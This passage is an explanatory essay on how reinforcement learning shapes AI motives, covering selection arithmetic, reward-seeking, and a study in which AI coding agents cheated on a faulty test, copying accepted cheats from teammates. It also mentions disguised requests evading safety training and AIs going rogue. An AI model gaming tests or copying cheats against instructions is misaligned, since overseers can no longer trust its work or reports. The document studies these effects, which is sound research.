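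Suppose a grader checks only whether answers are correct, but confident answers are correct more often. Half the answers are confident, and training reinforces these by a factor of 1.2 and the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1 and the average reinforcement is 1, so the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 60%. After five rounds it is 88%. A habit that started in 1 answer in 1,000 would need about 17 rounds to reach half. What a model does before reinforcement learning therefore affects which habits have time to become common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also makes this point.

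Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even though variety might seem a good way to prevent bad habits. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests this may be because training reinforces widely useful ways of thinking in more circumstances.

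If 10,000 practice attempts are spread evenly over 10 tasks, a trick that works on only one task has 1,000 chances to be reinforced. With 1,000 tasks, it has only 10. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way, but so is a sincere wish to do what people want, so task variety alone doesn't favor one over the other. Reward-seeking gains an advantage wherever the grader rewards something that people did not intend.

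### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's surroundings can change its behaviour without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents had to write computer programs, but one of the tests of their work was faulty, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

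In one experiment, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, including whether the system had accepted it.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Like plants A and B at 20 °C, it and gpt-4.1 behaved much the same until their surroundings changed. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the difference may depend on the task.

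Cheating spread even when the cheats were caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. But most agents cheated even after a warning if the system had already accepted a cheat.

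Cheating also carried over to a second problem, which started with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect came from the conversation.

These results may not reflect a change in the agents' values. Besides making cheating seem permitted, a cheat in the record shows an agent how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming.

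### Whether familiar motives are safe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about this shortly before joining Anthropic, thinks human text gives developers an important advantage. A model must understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early in its training. It could understand these concepts without caring about them, but he thinks early understanding makes them more likely to shape its motives. Like Pope, he contrasts this with evolution.

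He also points out that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. When current models misbehave, they usually do so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or playing a role. He thinks people who count the misbehaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the good behaviour as evidence that it is easier.

The experiments only partly support him. A model's pattern of refusals barely changes when its post-training data is reshuffled, and training on good traits gives some protection against harmful prompts and narrow harmful training. But disguised requests get past safety training, even harmless further training can weaken it, and one accepted cheat corrupted most agents of some models. Strong reward pressure also made o3 more responsive to its grader, at least without safety training. Some of these failures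 resemble human ones, so a humanlike motive can still be bad. Vaid notes that people, too, break rules more readily when they see others do it.

Familiar behaviour may also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that two networks can do equally well in training but work differently inside, and so behave differently elsewhere. They add that training may favour a simple, misaligned solution over a more complex, aligned one. In the theory they use, each solution has a cost of approximately

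*n*ℓ + λ ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, ℓ is the average error and λ measures complexity. The solution with the lower cost is more probable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aligned solution's average error is 0.01 lower than the misaligned solution's, but its λ is 10 higher. In the theory, learning then favours the misaligned solution until there are about 9,100 examples. If the two solutions differ only in rare situations, the gap in error might be 0.001, and learning would favour the misaligned solution until there were about 117,000. The theory describes an idealised form of learning, and nobody knows how closely the training of large models follows it. But it shows how a model could learn the wrong values from data that contain no mistakes.

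The situations that matter most may be missing from the data. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations where an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can't safely test a powerful AI in such situations, so its good behaviour has to carry over from safer ones on the first try. Carlsmith suspects that current models' motives would look strange if people fully understood them, and he accepts that this makes it harder to predict what those models would do.
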